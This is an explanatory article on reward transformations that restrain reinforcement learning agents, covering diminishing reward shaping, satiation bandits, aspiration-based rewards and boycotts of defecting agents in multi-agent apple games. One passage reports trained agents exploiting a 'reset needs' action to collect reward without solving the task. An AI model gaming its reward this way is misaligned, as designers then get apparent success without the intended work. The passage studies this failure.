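# Reward Transformations That Make Reinforcement Learning Agents Less Greedy

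## Rewards, returns and diminishing satisfaction

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that use trial and error to train a program, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to make its total reward as large as possible. In this standard setup, the number of rewards the agent has already collected does not reduce how much the next one counts. An agent that earns one point per apple gains as much from the thousandth apple as from the first, so it picks every apple it can reach.

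A designer who wants a more restrained agent can transform its reward so that repeated gains add less. The agent still collects the original reward but learns from the transformed one. Designers usually do this for the benefit of others. In *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018) were concerned that where agents differ in ability, the stronger ones may take most of a shared resource and leave the weaker ones "starving". In one of their test games, agents gather apples on a five-by-five grid. A simpler version, with one agent and one choice, can serve as an example. At every step an apple is within reach, and the agent either takes it for a reward of 1 or leaves it for a reward of 0.

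Sun and colleagues use "greedy" to mean taking as much of a resource as possible. In textbooks, greedy action selection means choosing the action the agent currently rates best, rather than trying another to learn more about it. The two senses are largely unrelated. An agent that has learned to leave every second apple may still use greedy action selection, if it rates leaving the apple best at that step. Sun and colleagues trained their "non-greedy" agents with an "epsilon-greedy" rule, under which an agent picks a random action with some small probability and the best-rated action otherwise. Murphy (2024), in his survey *Reinforcement Learning*, also calls agents "too greedy" when they give later rewards too little weight, though "short-sighted" is a clearer word for this.

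### The decision problem and the return

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It has six parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted
- a distribution over starting states
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives the reward for action a in state s
- a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The apple example has one state, "an apple is within reach", and two actions, take and leave, which both lead back to that state.

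The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some step onward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount keeps this sum finite when the task never ends, and it gives earlier rewards more weight. In Murphy's illustration, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and one after 17 steps for 0.84. The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as a survival probability, where the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

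A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. When chance is involved, the agent aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. An optimal policy achieves this. With γ = 0.9, the policy "always take" gives the apple agent a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Taking every second apple, starting with the first, gives about 5.26, and leaving them all gives 0.

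Making the agent more patient does not change this ranking. Raising γ to 0.99 lifts the return of "always take" from 10 to 100, but leaving an apple still loses one apple's worth of reward at that step, with nothing in exchange. If stripping the trees today meant fewer apples tomorrow, a far-sighted agent would hold back even with an ordinary reward, but only to collect more apples in the long run.

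### Q-values and Q-learning

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action once and then follows a given policy. Optimal Q-values assume that it follows an optimal policy afterwards. They satisfy a recursive condition, Bellman's optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of [the largest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′]

Here s′ is the next state. For the apple agent, taking an apple is the best action, so its Q-value x satisfies x = 1 + 0.9x, which gives x = 10. Leaving the apple yields 0 now and the best continuation afterwards, so its Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The difference of 1 is the reward from the apple left behind. Greedy action selection therefore takes an apple at every step, however many the agent already has.

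An agent usually does not know the reward function or the transition probabilities in advance. Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates the Q-values from experience. After each step, the agent revises its estimate for the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The bracket holds the gap between a fresh estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes. Suppose both estimates start at zero and α is 0.5. The first apple raises the estimate for "take" to 0.5. The second raises it to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.45 − 0.5) = 0.975. If the agent now leaves an apple, the estimate for "leave" rises as well, to about 0.44, because another apple comes next and the agent can take that one. With more experience the estimates approach 10 and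 9. For a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning converges to the optimal Q-values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. (Sun and colleagues print this same update under the name SARSA. That is a close relative which uses the next action the agent actually takes; the maximum over next actions makes the formula Q-learning.)

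### Diminishing marginal utility and concave functions

Economists have long assumed diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each additional unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before it. For example, a person's first apple of the day does more for them than the tenth. Sun and colleagues applied this principle to an agent's rewards.

Its mathematical form is the concave function, a function whose slope never rises. The square root is a simple case. For one, two, three and four apples it gives 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, so the successive apples add 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. The hundredth adds only 0.05. The formal definition is that for any two amounts x and y, and any probability p,

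f(px + (1 − p)y) ≥ p f(x) + (1 − p) f(y).

The graph of a concave function never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. A straight line is also concave, so gains shrink only where the function curves.

The choice of curve matters in practice. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, list the three most common concave functions in economics and psychology, each with a parameter α > 0 (unrelated to the learning rate) that controls how strongly the function bends:

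| Function | Formula for an amount c | Behaviour as c grows |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−αc) | levels off below a ceiling of 1 |
| Isoelastic | (c^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), or ln c when α = 1 | rises ever more slowly; has a ceiling only if α is above 1 |
| Quadratic | c − αc² | peaks at c = 1/(2α), then falls |

(Skalse and Abate omit the minus sign from the exponential's exponent, which would make utility fall as c grows.) The square root is the isoelastic function with α = ½, up to a scaling and a constant. Unlike the others, the quadratic has a peak. With α = 0.05 it peaks at ten apples, and the eleventh makes the agent worse off, so economists normally restrict its use to amounts below the peak.

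With the other two functions, each additional gain is smaller but still positive. An apple agent that learns from the square root of its total, and has nothing else to do, will therefore keep taking apples forever. Diminishing gains restrain the agent only when they are weighed against something else, such as effort. Suppose that picking an apple carries an effort penalty of 0.1. The 25th apple adds 0.101 to the square root of the total and the 26th adds 0.099, so the agent takes 25 apples and stops. With the original reward, it would gain a net 0.9 from every apple and never stop.

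The concavity that makes later apples count for less also makes the agent risk-averse, which a designer may or may not want. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or 0 at even odds. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so an ordinary agent chooses it. If the agent instead learns from the square root of what it earns, the sure 5 becomes 2.24 and the gamble becomes ½ × √11 + ½ × √0 = 1.66, so the agent chooses the sure 5. The gamble's new value is well below the square root of its original average, √5.5 = 2.35. This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which states that for a concave f and an uncertain amount X, the average of f(X) is at most f of the average of X.

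### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Many changes to a reward have no effect on what the agent should do. The simplest is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. If each apple gives a reward of 2, the Q-values in the example become 20 and 18, and taking is still best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, include positive linear transformations among the changes that preserve the optimal policy, along with potential-based shaping terms, their main subject. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show the stronger result that positive scaling preserves how the agent ranks any two gambles over full sequences of events.

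Adding a constant is also harmless in a continuing task, one that never ends. A constant c on every step adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. With c = 3 and γ = 0.9, the Q-values of take and leave become 40 and 39. This result depends on the task never ending. If the apple agent could also go home and end the episode, subtracting 2 from every step's reward would make going home immediately its best choice, because every further step would bring a negative reward.

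A transformation therefore has to be nonlinear, or depend on the agent's history, to make a continuing agent hold back. Sometimes nonlinearity is not enough. The apple agent's reward is always 0 or 1, and a straight line runs through any two points. Any increasing function of that single reward, however curved, is therefore equivalent to a positive scaling plus a constant, and the agent still takes every apple.

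For the thousandth apple to count for less than the first, the transformed reward has to depend on what the agent has already taken. A reward function R(s, a) can do this only if the state includes a record of it. Adding such a record is always possible in principle, as Murphy points out that expanding the state to include the past can recover the Markov property. However, this gives the agent a larger problem to learn.

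### Four places to bend a reward

Designers have applied concave curves to the reward at four points, and the same curve can lead to quite different behaviour depending on the point.

- **Recent takings.** The designer multiplies each reward by a factor that falls as the agent's takings over the last few steps rise, which is the method Sun and colleagues call diminishing reward shaping. The place matters because the effect wears off: after a long enough pause, the next apple pays in full again.

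- **The running total.** The designer applies a concave function to everything the agent has collected so far. Here waiting restores nothing, so the thousandth apple adds little even after a long pause. The agent needs the total, or "stock", as part of its state, and according to *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), including it lets dynamic programming (the step-by-step solution of Bellman-type equations) solve problems that it cannot solve otherwise.

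- **Each reward separately.** The designer applies the function to every reward as it arrives, with no memory of earlier ones. This penalises large payments and leaves frequent ones alone: under the square root, a crate of nine apples pays 3, while nine apples picked one at a time pay 9 before discounting. Such a change can alter the best policy when rewards come in several sizes, and Skalse and colleagues note that increasing functions that keep zero at zero do not, in general, preserve optimal policies.

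- **Each of several objectives.** The designer keeps separate accounts for, say, apples and water, bends each one, and only then adds them. The agent gains most from whichever it has less of: nine apples and one unit of water give √9 + √1 = 4, while five of each give about 4.47. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function on the same states can reproduce a ranking of policies by their expected returns on several objectives only if that ranking comes from a fixed linear weighting of the objectives. Part of the intuition they offer is that the best next choice may depend on how much of each the agent already has.

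## Scaling each reward by what was recently taken

Under diminishing reward shaping, an apple counts for less if the agent has taken others in the last few steps. Sun and colleagues changed only the reward, so a designer can add the method to most existing learning algorithms. At each step:

1. The agent adds up the original rewards it received over the previous W steps. This total is the window sum, I.
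2. It computes a factor F(I), where F is a function that never rises as I grows.
3. It multiplies the original reward for its current action by this factor.
4. It learns from the product, R(s, a) × F(I).

The agent also receives I as part of its state, although this one number may not give it enough memory. Sun and colleagues call the product the agent's "mental reward", but they evaluate their agents by the apples the agents collect.

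Equation 7 in the 2018 paper is wrong because it sets F equal to the window sum itself, which makes rewards increase with recent taking instead of diminishing. The first apple would give no reward, because the sum starts at zero, and with W = 3 an agent that kept taking apples would soon receive 3 for each one. *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) gives the coherent definition used above, in which I is the window sum and F is a separate, non-increasing function of it.

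### Aims and local information

Sun and colleagues wanted stronger agents to leave something for weaker ones when there is enough for everyone, but still to end up with more. They also wanted a method that takes little computation, works with most reinforcement learning algorithms, does not require agents to know what the others have received, and lets the designer adjust how much the agents hold back.

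The main practical advantage of diminishing reward shaping is that an agent needs only a record of its own recent rewards. In an earlier proposal by Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), each agent learns from the sum of everyone's rewards, so it has to observe them all. The designer applies the same shaping rule to every agent, strong or weak. A weak agent seldom collects much within W steps, so its factor stays high and the rule hardly affects it. In the two-agent grid games, the weaker agent collected more as a result.

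### Three factor functions

Sun and colleagues tested three forms, each with a parameter τ (tau) that the designer chooses:

| Form | Transformed reward |
|---|---|
| Exponential | R × e^(−I/τ) |
| Step to zero | R if I is at most τ, otherwise 0 |
| Step to minus one | R if I is at most τ, otherwise −1 |

The exponential starts reducing the reward with the first apple, while the two step functions leave it unchanged up to a threshold. Sun and colleagues recommend the step to zero or a similar step function, because it worked over a wider range of τ than the exponential.

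With the step to minus one, an agent above the threshold receives −1 whatever it does, even if it leaves the apple. This differs from the general formula, where multiplying by −1 would turn the reward for an apple into −1 but leave the reward for waiting at 0.

### Take, take, wait

The apple agent illustrates these rules with W = 3 and τ = 2, the values Sun and colleagues used in 2019. One apple is available at every step and there is no discounting, so the agent tries to maximize its average transformed reward per step. The table gives this average for several repeating plans.

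| Plan | Apples taken | Step to zero | Step to minus one | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every apple | all | 0 | −1 | 0.22 |
| Take, take, take, wait | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.28 |
| Take, take, wait | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.25 |
| Take, wait | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Take three, wait three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.33 |

With the step to minus one, the best plan is take-take-wait. Any three consecutive steps then contain exactly two apples, so the window sum stays at 2 and the agent receives the full reward of 1 for each apple. A third apple in a row would also give a reward of 1, because the window before it contains only two apples. However, it would raise the window sum to 3, and the agent would receive −1 on the next step even if it waited. The four steps would give 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, or 1/2 per step. If the agent never waits, it receives 1 for each of its first three apples and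 −1 on every later step, so its average reward tends to −1.

With the step to zero, waiting after the third apple carries no penalty, and take-take-take-wait becomes the best plan at 3/4, because a fourth apple in a row never gives a positive reward. A true factor of −1 would also make this plan the best. Two programmers, one following the general formula and the other the printed special case, would therefore train agents that behave differently.

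Under the exponential, successive apples after three waits give rewards of 1, 0.61 and 0.37, and a fourth would give 0.22. The agent does best by taking three apples in a burst and then waiting three steps for the window to empty. It takes half the apples, fewer than under either step function. Whether this pattern suits a weaker neighbour would depend on how quickly apples spoil or regrow.

Sun and colleagues write in the 2018 paper that, except with the exponential, "increasing τ can generally make stronger agent less greedy", but the formula implies the reverse for an agent on its own. In these plans, with the step to zero and W = 3, thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 lead the best-performing agent to take 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and all of the apples. With the step to minus one, the shares are none, 1/3, 2/3 and all. A higher threshold lets the agent take more before the reward drops, and a threshold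 of 3 has no effect because the window can never hold more than three apples. The sentence may have its direction reversed, or it may describe an effect of training two agents together that the formula does not predict. Either way, a designer should expect a lower threshold to bring more restraint.

The 2018 formulas also contain a smaller slip, in that both branches cover a window sum equal to τ. If an implementer used the lower reward in that case, a threshold of 2 would behave like a threshold of 1, and the best share of apples would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, or from 2/3 to 1/3. The 2019 definition removes the ambiguity by giving the full reward at τ.

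The rule gives the agent a reason to space out its hauls but not to make them smaller, a gap that the one-apple example doesn't show. The factor depends only on earlier steps, so a large haul within a single step earns its full reward. In the 2019 test, a strong agent could collect five apples in one step. After three waits, such a haul would earn 5, and the three penalised waits that follow would subtract 3, for a net gain of 2 over four steps.

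### Waiting restores the reward

In all these plans, the agent waits because waiting restores the reward for later apples, not because it has had enough.

Waiting also means giving up reward now for a better return later, so a sufficiently short-sighted agent will not do it. With the step to minus one and τ = 2, the agent passes up the third apple only if its discount factor γ is above about 0.54. Below that, it takes the apple and incurs the penalty one step later. Sun and colleagues used 0.99 in 2018, well above that threshold.

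Researchers have studied this kind of planning in more detail in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns their rewards from experience. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) describes the model most similar to the window sum, in which the loss from an action depends on how many times the agent has chosen it in the last m steps, including the current one. In an example with two actions and m = 2, an action has a loss of 1 if the agent also chose it on the previous step, and 0 otherwise. Repeating either action gives a loss of 1 on every step after the first, while alternating gives no loss. Comparing the agent only with plans that repeat one action would not show that repetition is a mistake.

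The usual measure of performance in this field is regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best plan. Malik and colleagues built an algorithm whose regret over T steps with K actions grows no faster than mK√T, apart from logarithmic factors. This is far better than treating every sequence of m recent actions as a separate state, since there are K^m such sequences. *Linear Bandits with Memory* (2023) proves that the regret of an agent that simply picks the highest immediate reward can grow in proportion to T, which means the agent keeps falling short at a steady rate. Liu and Jia (2026), in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, present an algorithm that plans ahead, and the length of the memory appears in its regret bound only in a separate term that barely grows with T. They assume that the learner knows how past actions affect rewards, which the designer of a factor F could tell it.

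### Satiation that recovers

In diminishing reward shaping, an apple the agent has taken counts fully until it falls outside the time window, and then not at all. Real satiation fades more gradually. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2024) describes a person who eats one slice of food every two hours. The value of another slice falls after each one and rises again as hunger returns.

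Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, built a model of this process for recommender systems, where a listener tires of a song and later enjoys it again. Each arm k has a satiation level s, which starts at zero and, once the agent has first chosen the arm, changes as follows:

s(t) = γₖ × [s(t − 1) + u(t − 1)] + noise

Here u is 1 if the agent chose the arm on the previous step and 0 otherwise. The retention factor γₖ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly satiation fades and has nothing to do with discounting. Choosing the arm pays

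reward = bₖ − λₖ × s(t)

where bₖ is the arm's base reward and λₖ sets how strongly satiation reduces it.

Suppose that taking an apple has b = 1, λ = 1 and a retention factor of ½, that leaving always gives a reward of 0, and that there is no noise. Consecutive apples then give rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. An agent that considers only the next reward never stops taking apples, because each one still gives more than leaving. Its average reward therefore tends to zero. Taking every second apple keeps the reward for each at 2/3, which averages 1/3 per step. Taking two in three, or one in three, averages 2/7 per step.

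Leqi and colleagues prove that always choosing the arm with the highest immediate reward is optimal if all arms have the same base reward, retention factor and sensitivity to satiation, again without noise. The agent then cycles through the arms in turn. They compare this with the variety-seeking that marketing researchers observe in shoppers even after accounting for price and promotion. When the arms differ, resting the best one can earn more reward overall. In a three-step case of their example, with both retention factors at ½ and base rewards of 1 and 1.75, choosing the highest immediate reward each time earns a total of 4, while resting the better arm on the second step earns 4.25.

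The time needed to find the best sequence grows quickly with the size of the problem. With five arms and 30 steps, an exact solution took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 steps took under two seconds and collected a similar reward. If the agent does not know the satiation parameters, it can choose each arm many times in a row, estimate the parameters from the declining rewards, and use them to plan. Leqi and colleagues prove that the regret of this method, measured against the best plan for each block, grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average regret per step shrinks as the number of steps T increases.

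In rebounding bandits, the listener actually enjoys the song less, so an agent that allows for this serves the listener better. Diminishing reward shaping has a different purpose, and the designer imposes the decline.

The calculations above also describe ideal agents, which training may not produce. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with needs that grow over time and a reward for relieving them. Each need h lies between 0 and 1, the agent's total drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward is the fall in D from one step to the next. Because the needs are squared, the same amount of relief earns less as a need approaches zero. Lowering a need from 1 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.19, while lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.03. The rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the agent can never collect more than its starting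 drive, which was 0.75 in these experiments.

Metoyer then gave the agent an extra action that reset all its needs to zero. In a grid task that required finding a key and opening a door, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, against 71 of 80 without it. Yet on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route that solved the task earned more than 0.75, the most that any failing agent could earn. The best plans used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. In one set of runs, subtracting 0.1 from the reward for each reset restored success every time. Because this scheme rewards relief itself, the results do not transfer directly to a window sum. They do show that capping satisfaction does not guarantee that a trained agent will find the sensible plan.

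### Satisfaction measured against a rising expectation

An apple can also lose its appeal because the agent has come to expect it. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, which is easy to confuse with satiation. According to *Subjective functions* (2025), one study of a gambling task found that people's momentary well-being depended strongly on how recent outcomes compared with their expectations.

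Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, gave Q-learning agents a transformed reward with three parts:

f = w₁ × r + w₂ × [r − Q(s, a)] + w₃ × (r − ρ)

The first part is the original reward r. The second compares r with the agent's current estimate Q(s, a), which rises as the agent keeps getting good results. The third compares r with an aspiration level ρ (rho), which the designer sets. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1.

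Neither comparison restrains the apple agent. Suppose that only the expectation term counts, with w₂ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The reward for taking an apple starts at 1 and falls towards 0.09 as the agent's estimate for taking rises. But once the agent has learned the value of each action, leaving an apple gives a reward of −0.41, so the agent takes every one. The aspiration term on its own only scales every reward and subtracts a constant, which doesn't change the best choice in a task that never ends. Waiting brings only a negative reward here, whereas under diminishing reward shaping it raises the reward for the next apple.

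In larger environments, these comparisons can push an agent to seek more. Dubey and colleagues placed agents in a 7 × 7 grid with food in one square. An agent with an aspiration level receives a negative reward wherever it finds no food, so untried squares look better than those it has tried, and it explores quickly. Over 2,500 steps, agents with only the aspiration term collected 2,097 units of food on average, against 1,322 for agents with the ordinary reward. When the food moved every 1,250 steps over a lifetime of 5,000, the ordinary agents collected 840 units, those with an aspiration level 2,669, and those with both comparisons 2,846. A high aspiration level helped here because the old square gave a negative reward as soon as the food was gone.

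Part of this advantage comes from comparison with weak explorers, since the ordinary agents explored only by occasionally acting at random. In a ten-armed bandit with fixed reward distributions, an established exploration method earned 4,876, slightly more than the 4,796 earned by the best agents with a changing aspiration level. The aspiration level also needs careful tuning. In a larger grid where food was harder to reach and each meal sent the agent back to the start, agents with only the aspiration term sometimes took needlessly long routes to the food, because they had learned to rate the starting squares so badly that they put off returning there. Adding the expectation term prevented this.

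Dubey and colleagues treat the transformed reward as a rough stand-in for the agent's happiness, while acknowledging that this is a very simple definition. In a bandit whose rewards drifted constantly, the best strategy they found was to raise the aspiration level a little at every step. Agents that did so earned 34,609 on average, compared with 32,220 for ordinary agents, but their transformed reward, and so their happiness by this definition, kept falling. Dubey and colleagues suggest that similar habits of mind may help explain why people overconsume.

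## Restraint among unequal agents and the incentive to drop it

Sun and colleagues twice tested diminishing reward shaping on groups of unequal agents that shared apples. In 2018 the weaker agent gained, but in 2019 restraint reduced the strong agent's harvest by a fifth and the weaker agents gained almost nothing.

### Fast and slow agents on a small grid

The 2018 games run for 1,000 rounds on a grid. With two agents, the stronger one makes two moves per round and the weaker one makes one. With three agents, the strongest makes three moves per round. Each agent sees the whole map, including the others' positions, but not what the others have collected.

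In Gathering, the five-by-five apple game, apples grow only on some of the central squares, so the agents keep meeting there. By default, an apple grows back five rounds after an agent picks it, and the window length W is also 5. Sun and colleagues adapted the game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), where players can also tag each other with a beam. Tagging earns no reward in itself, but ordinary agents learned to tag aggressively where apples were scarce. The adapted version has no beam, so the stronger agent's only advantage is its speed.

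In Hunter Prey, where W is 10, the agents chase a single prey, which returns only after one of them catches it. To speed up training, Sun and colleagues added a bonus for moving closer to the prey and applied the diminishing factor to the catch reward and the bonus together. In both games, each agent trained its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, and treated the other agents as part of the environment.

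Sun and colleagues scored the outcomes in two ways. One score is the entropy of the agents' shares:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first agent's share of everything the group collected, p₂ the second agent's share, and so on. For two agents, the entropy is 1 when they split the apples equally, 0.81 when one has three quarters, and 0.47 when one has nine tenths. Because only the shares count, two agents that picked a single apple each in 1,000 rounds would also score 1. The other score, the group's total, would show how little they collected. The total matters particularly in these games because nothing regrows until an agent has taken what was there, so each apple left on the tree delays the next. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) also treats fairness as a matter of how returns are distributed, not how large they are.

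Even together, the two scores measure the stated aim only loosely. Sun and colleagues wanted stronger agents to end up with more, but entropy is highest when shares are equal, so the best design is not the one with the highest entropy. Neither score directly measures how much the weakest agent received.

With diminishing rewards, the weaker agent collected more in both games, and entropy rose. Results were similar when three agents played Gathering. Sun and colleagues published all these results only as bar charts, which show the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

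The bar charts also compare abundant and scarce apples, using a step function with a threshold of 6. The stronger agent stopped dominating only when apples were abundant, at a spawn rate of 1/5. At 1/20, the rule hardly changed its behaviour. The threshold probably explains much of this. Suppose apples grow on nine squares. At a rate of 1/5, the grid can supply up to nine apples every five rounds, enough to take a fast agent past six. At 1/20, it supplies 2.25 on average, so even an agent that took every apple would seldom reach the threshold, and its reward would usually stay the same.

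Sun and colleagues consider this a merit because they wanted strong agents to hold back only once they were "satisfied". But a weak agent is most likely to starve when apples are scarce. To protect it during a shortage, a designer would have to lower the threshold to match the supply, which requires knowing the supply in advance.

### What the strong agent's restraint bought

In the 2019 study, Sun and colleagues put five agents on a 20 × 20 grid of apple trees. One strong agent could collect five apples in one step, while the four weak agents needed two steps. Under the rule, every agent learned from the step to minus one, with W = 3 and a threshold of 2. After 30,000 training episodes, the researchers averaged what each agent collected over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. They then let the strong agent learn from its ordinary reward while the others kept to the rule. The last four rows below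 show the results when the weak agents boycotted the strong agent with increasing force. The group totals are calculated from the two averages.

| Situation | Each weak agent | Strong agent | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the rule | 796.2 | 887.2 | 4,072.0 |
| Strong agent drops it | 795.5 | 1,110.0 | 4,292.0 |
| Boycott ratio 0.5 | 791.2 | 1,045.0 | 4,209.8 |
| Boycott ratio 1.0 | 777.8 | 969.0 | 4,080.2 |
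| Boycott ratio 1.5 | 762.2 | 869.6 | 3,918.4 |
| Boycott ratio 2.0 | 703.1 | 859.6 | 3,672.0 |

The strong agent gives up about 223 apples by following the rule, while the four weak agents gain 0.7 each, fewer than three apples in total. The gap between strong and weak narrows from 314.5 to 91.0, almost entirely because the strong agent has less. Sun and colleagues give the smaller gap as 81.0, which does not match their own table.

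When the strong agent complies, entropy rises but Nash welfare falls. Entropy, calculated from the table, goes from 2.307 to 2.321, close to the five-agent maximum of 2.322. Nash welfare, which *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) uses to score groups, is essentially the geometric mean of the agents' returns. It responds to both the total and the balance, and for a fixed total it is highest when all returns are equal. On the 2019 figures, it is about 814 when the strong agent complies and 850 when it does not.

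The weak agents gained little, while the weak agent in the 2018 games gained visibly. One plausible reason is the size of the grid. On the five-by-five grid used in 2018, an apple that the fast agent leaves is a few moves from the slow one. The 2019 grid is sixteen times larger, and the weak agents may already have had as many apples nearby as they could use. They also had to keep to the threshold themselves. Sun and colleagues report no run in which all five agents ignored the rule, so the table shows only the effect of the strong agent's restraint when the others are already holding back.

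### Detecting and boycotting the agent that defects

An agent that can earn 25% more by dropping the rule has a strong incentive to do so, and in a decentralised system nobody can inspect or change how it computes its reward. Sun and colleagues proposed that the compliant agents enforce the rule themselves.

The other agents first need to identify the defector. Sun and colleagues trained a small neural network on 10,000 records of agents' rewards over time, half from agents that followed the rule and half from agents that did not. It classified unseen records with high accuracy, which improved with longer records.

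The compliant agents then learn from a new reward:

own reward − B × (average reward that the flagged agents collected on this step)

The boycott ratio B sets the strength of the penalty. With B = 1.5 and one flagged agent, each apple that the defector picks costs every compliant agent 1.5. A compliant agent therefore benefits from reaching an apple before the defector does, even if another apple was easier to reach. (When no agent is flagged, the printed formula divides zero by zero, so a programmer has to set the penalty to zero in that case.)

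In the table, a ratio of 1.0 is too weak to remove the strong agent's gain from defecting. At 1.5, the strong agent collects 869.6 apples by defecting, fewer than the 887.2 it gets by complying, and each weak agent has about 33 fewer apples than if it had tolerated the defector. Raising the ratio from 1.5 to 2.0 reduces the defector's total by only ten apples and each weak agent's by 59.

If the threat works, nobody defects and the boycott takes nothing from the compliant agents. But once an agent has defected, a compliant agent that cares only about apples would do better to leave the punishing to others. Sun and colleagues did not test this incentive, because every compliant agent in their experiments learned from the boycott reward. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, that punishment deters defection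 but an agent that punishes persistently may harm its own interests. Its agents vary their probability of punishing, which reduces the number of punishments that hurt the punisher and achieve nothing.

Sun and colleagues also tested the boycott on a simpler rule that limited equally capable agents to three apples at a time. In a ten-agent version, eight agents always complied and two could choose whether to comply. The table shows the average number of apples for one of these two.

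| Boycott | This agent's choice | The other complies | The other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Comply | 728.1 | 677.4 |
| None | Defect | 935.0 | 844.2 |
| Ratio 2 | Comply | 728.1 | 683.1 |
| Ratio 2 | Defect | 481.0 | 677.8 |

Without the boycott, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which neither agent gains by changing its choice alone). The boycott makes mutual compliance the only equilibrium instead. An agent that defects alone then does much worse than if it had complied, but when the other agent also defects, the difference is only about five apples. This may be because the penalty formula averages over the flagged agents, so when both are flagged, each one's apples count half as much.

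In all these runs, Sun and colleagues assumed that at least 80% of agents comply from the start. They leave open how low that share could fall and how much harm a faulty detector would do. A false alarm would turn the whole group against an agent that had followed the rule.

Diminishing reward shaping was practical because agents needed only local information. Enforcement also removes that advantage, since an agent has to observe what the others take to catch and boycott a defector. Once agents have this information, they could learn directly from rewards that depend on how the others are doing.

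### Sharing the reward

The simplest such reward is the sum of everyone's. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested it in a two-player game called Coins, where each player has a colour. Any coin earns its collector 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs the other player 2. Under the summed reward such a theft is worth 1 − 2 = −1 to both players, and agents trained this way learned to collect only their own colour. They earned 68 points each on average, against 2 each for pairs of selfish agents. (Sun and colleagues object that the method works only in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In Coins, a coin of the player's own colour is a gain that costs nobody anything.)

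A purely cooperative agent is easy to exploit. In the published scores, one paired with a selfish partner scored about −56 points while the partner scored about 109. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore trained each agent in both a cooperative and a selfish policy. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps estimating how much its partner has gained by not cooperating. When this gain passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cancel it, then cooperates again. Two such agents scored 63 points each. A partner facing one of them scored 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting, and a selfish agent trained against one learned to cooperate.

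Summing the agents' rewards works in Coins because theft lowers the total. It doesn't help a weak agent when a strong one gets to the apples first, since an apple adds 1 to the sum whoever eats it. In Gathering, where apples regrow only after an agent picks them, letting the fastest agent pick as much as it can even raises the sum.

Mohamed and colleagues found an uneven outcome in Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents give up eating to clean a river. Each of their five agents added the others' average recent reward to its own. The group harvested 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. The average return was about 300, but Nash welfare was only 70.

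*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) raises three further objections to a joint reward. An agent receives credit for successes it had no part in, and this problem worsens as the group grows. The other agents' rewards may be private. Agents trained on a group reward also adapt to their training partners, so they may do badly with new ones.

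### Penalising inequality

Hughes and colleagues instead gave each agent a distaste for unequal outcomes, following a model that the economists Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people. In a group of N agents, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

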